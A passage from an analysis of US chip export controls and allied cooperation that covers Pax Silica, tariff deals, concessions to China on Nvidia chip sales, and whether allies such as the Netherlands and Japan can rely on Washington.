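Pax Silica is a forum where governments talk and may fund projects together, whereas members of a control regime such as Wassenaar commit to requiring licences for the same items. After Sjoerdsma signed Pax Silica, Dutch officials still judged ASML's licence applications under the same rules.

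A forum can still prepare the way for controls. On 15 November 2026, ten governments, including those of Japan and South Korea, signed a further statement, the San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the declaration proposes five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience. The Netherlands did not sign, so the new group lacks the country that matters most for lithography. This may not mean the Dutch objected, since the event was a "founders retreat" and the Netherlands had joined late.

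The rewards of membership are also uncertain. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent.

Membership also does not guarantee easier access to American technology. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Four days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) was due to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, because of the risk that buyers would divert the chips. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements.

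### Tariffs and investment pledges since 2025

In the same rule, BIS says it will consider import restrictions, among other measures, against countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. This threat concerns AI chips, but Washington could make a similar one over chipmaking tools.

The main trade deals of 2025 were less explicit. President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April and then negotiated lower ones with individual partners:

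| Partner | Tariff on most goods | Investment pledge | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 15% | $550 billion | No specific public promise on chipmaking tools |
| South Korea | 15% | $350 billion | No specific public promise on chipmaking tools |
| EU | 15% | $600 billion expected from companies | General promise to cooperate |

The EU also said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to work towards American-style security requirements for them. The plan addressed leaks of American chips through Europe but did not commit the Netherlands to restrict more of ASML's machines.

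The timing gives little reason to think the tariffs produced new controls on tools. The Dutch announced their controls on inspection equipment in January 2025, and Japan published its large second revision in March, so both governments had decided before the April tariffs. Neither has made a comparable addition since its trade deal. The deals might contain private promises, but no later rule clearly reflects one.

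Trump also threatened a 100% tariff on imported chips in August 2025, with an exemption for companies that built factories in the United States. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. These measures gave Samsung and SK Hynix a reason to invest in America, but did not require Seoul to restrict its toolmakers. The investment was not assured either, because SK Hynix's New York project depended on permission to bring American tools into Dalian, which the Commerce Department was reluctant to give.

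American courts have also limited the tariffs Washington can threaten. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the 2025 tariffs did not authorise them. Tariffs on chips and cars are based on a different law, so the president kept some leverage.

Allies may fear that the United States will tie export controls to trade and security even when it has made no explicit threat. CSIS warns that applying American law to European companies could make governments worry that refusal would bring higher tariffs, or the loss of American weapons and intelligence. A government with such fears might give way, but it might also decide to depend less on the United States.

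### Concessions to China

While Washington was asking allies to do more, it was also bargaining over its own controls. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the administration had told BIS to avoid tough new measures against China during trade talks. BIS still issued its affiliates rule in September, but later suspended it under the truce with Beijing.

Nvidia's sales are a clearer example. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules. That summer it decided to allow the sales, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from them. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

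Selling chips to China while blocking chipmaking tools can be a consistent policy. If China can buy good American chips, its AI companies have less reason to help Huawei improve its chips, and controls on tools make it harder for Huawei to catch up. But the policy costs ASML and Tokyo Electron machine sales, while Nvidia earns money from customers who might otherwise have bought chips made on those machines.

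These concessions seem to have damaged trust more than they have changed allied controls. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan relaxed its rules on tools when Washington let Nvidia sell the H200, and Japan widened its control on AI chips in February 2026. Both governments still resist a ban on servicing, but they already did in 2024, before any of these concessions.

BIS's loss of experienced negotiators may have had a more practical effect, as no new three-country understanding has emerged since 2023. The allies' reluctance could also explain that.

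### Whether allies can rely on Washington

If an ally adopts a control and Washington later drops its own in exchange for Chinese soybean purchases, American firms could backfill the ally's lost sales by selling China the machines that the ally still withholds.

Suppose a control costs an ally €1 billion a year for five years, or €5 billion in total. The control also gives the ally security benefits worth €1.5 billion a year, but only while the United States keeps a matching control. If there is a 20% chance each year after the first that Washington trades its control away, the American control will last for an average of 3.4 of the five years. The ally can expect about €5 billion in benefits, barely enough to cover the cost. If the chance is 30%, the expected benefit falls to about €4.2 billion, and the ally would do better to refuse.

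The example depends on the ally keeping its control after Washington drops its own. The Dutch government can change its national list within days, which limits the risk, although ASML might not win back customers as quickly. The argument is also weaker for lithography than for etching or deposition, since no American firm could take ASML's place.

Supporters of linkage can reply that trade deals give Washington more to offer. Lower tariffs on cars are worth far more to Japan than the paperwork BIS saved allied exporters in 2024. But an ally also has to believe that the lower tariffs will last. Reagan's 1987 tariffs had published conditions, and he lifted the tariffs in stages as the figures improved. A similar deal today could reduce tariffs each time an ally put an agreed control into force, and restore them if the ally withdrew it. The ally would want the same protection in case the United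 States abandoned its side.

Congress could make American controls harder to trade away by writing them into law, as the MATCH Act would. Reagan opposed taking such choices from the president, and in his November 1987 statement he asked Congress not to force presidents to retaliate when it would be counterproductive.

Even if the MATCH Act becomes law, Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how aggressively to apply it, and thinks Trump could decline to enforce the toughest parts to protect relations with Xi. That might spare ASML for a time, but a later administration could enforce the law strictly. ASML's Chinese customers would have reason to look for other suppliers whether or not it is strictly enforced.
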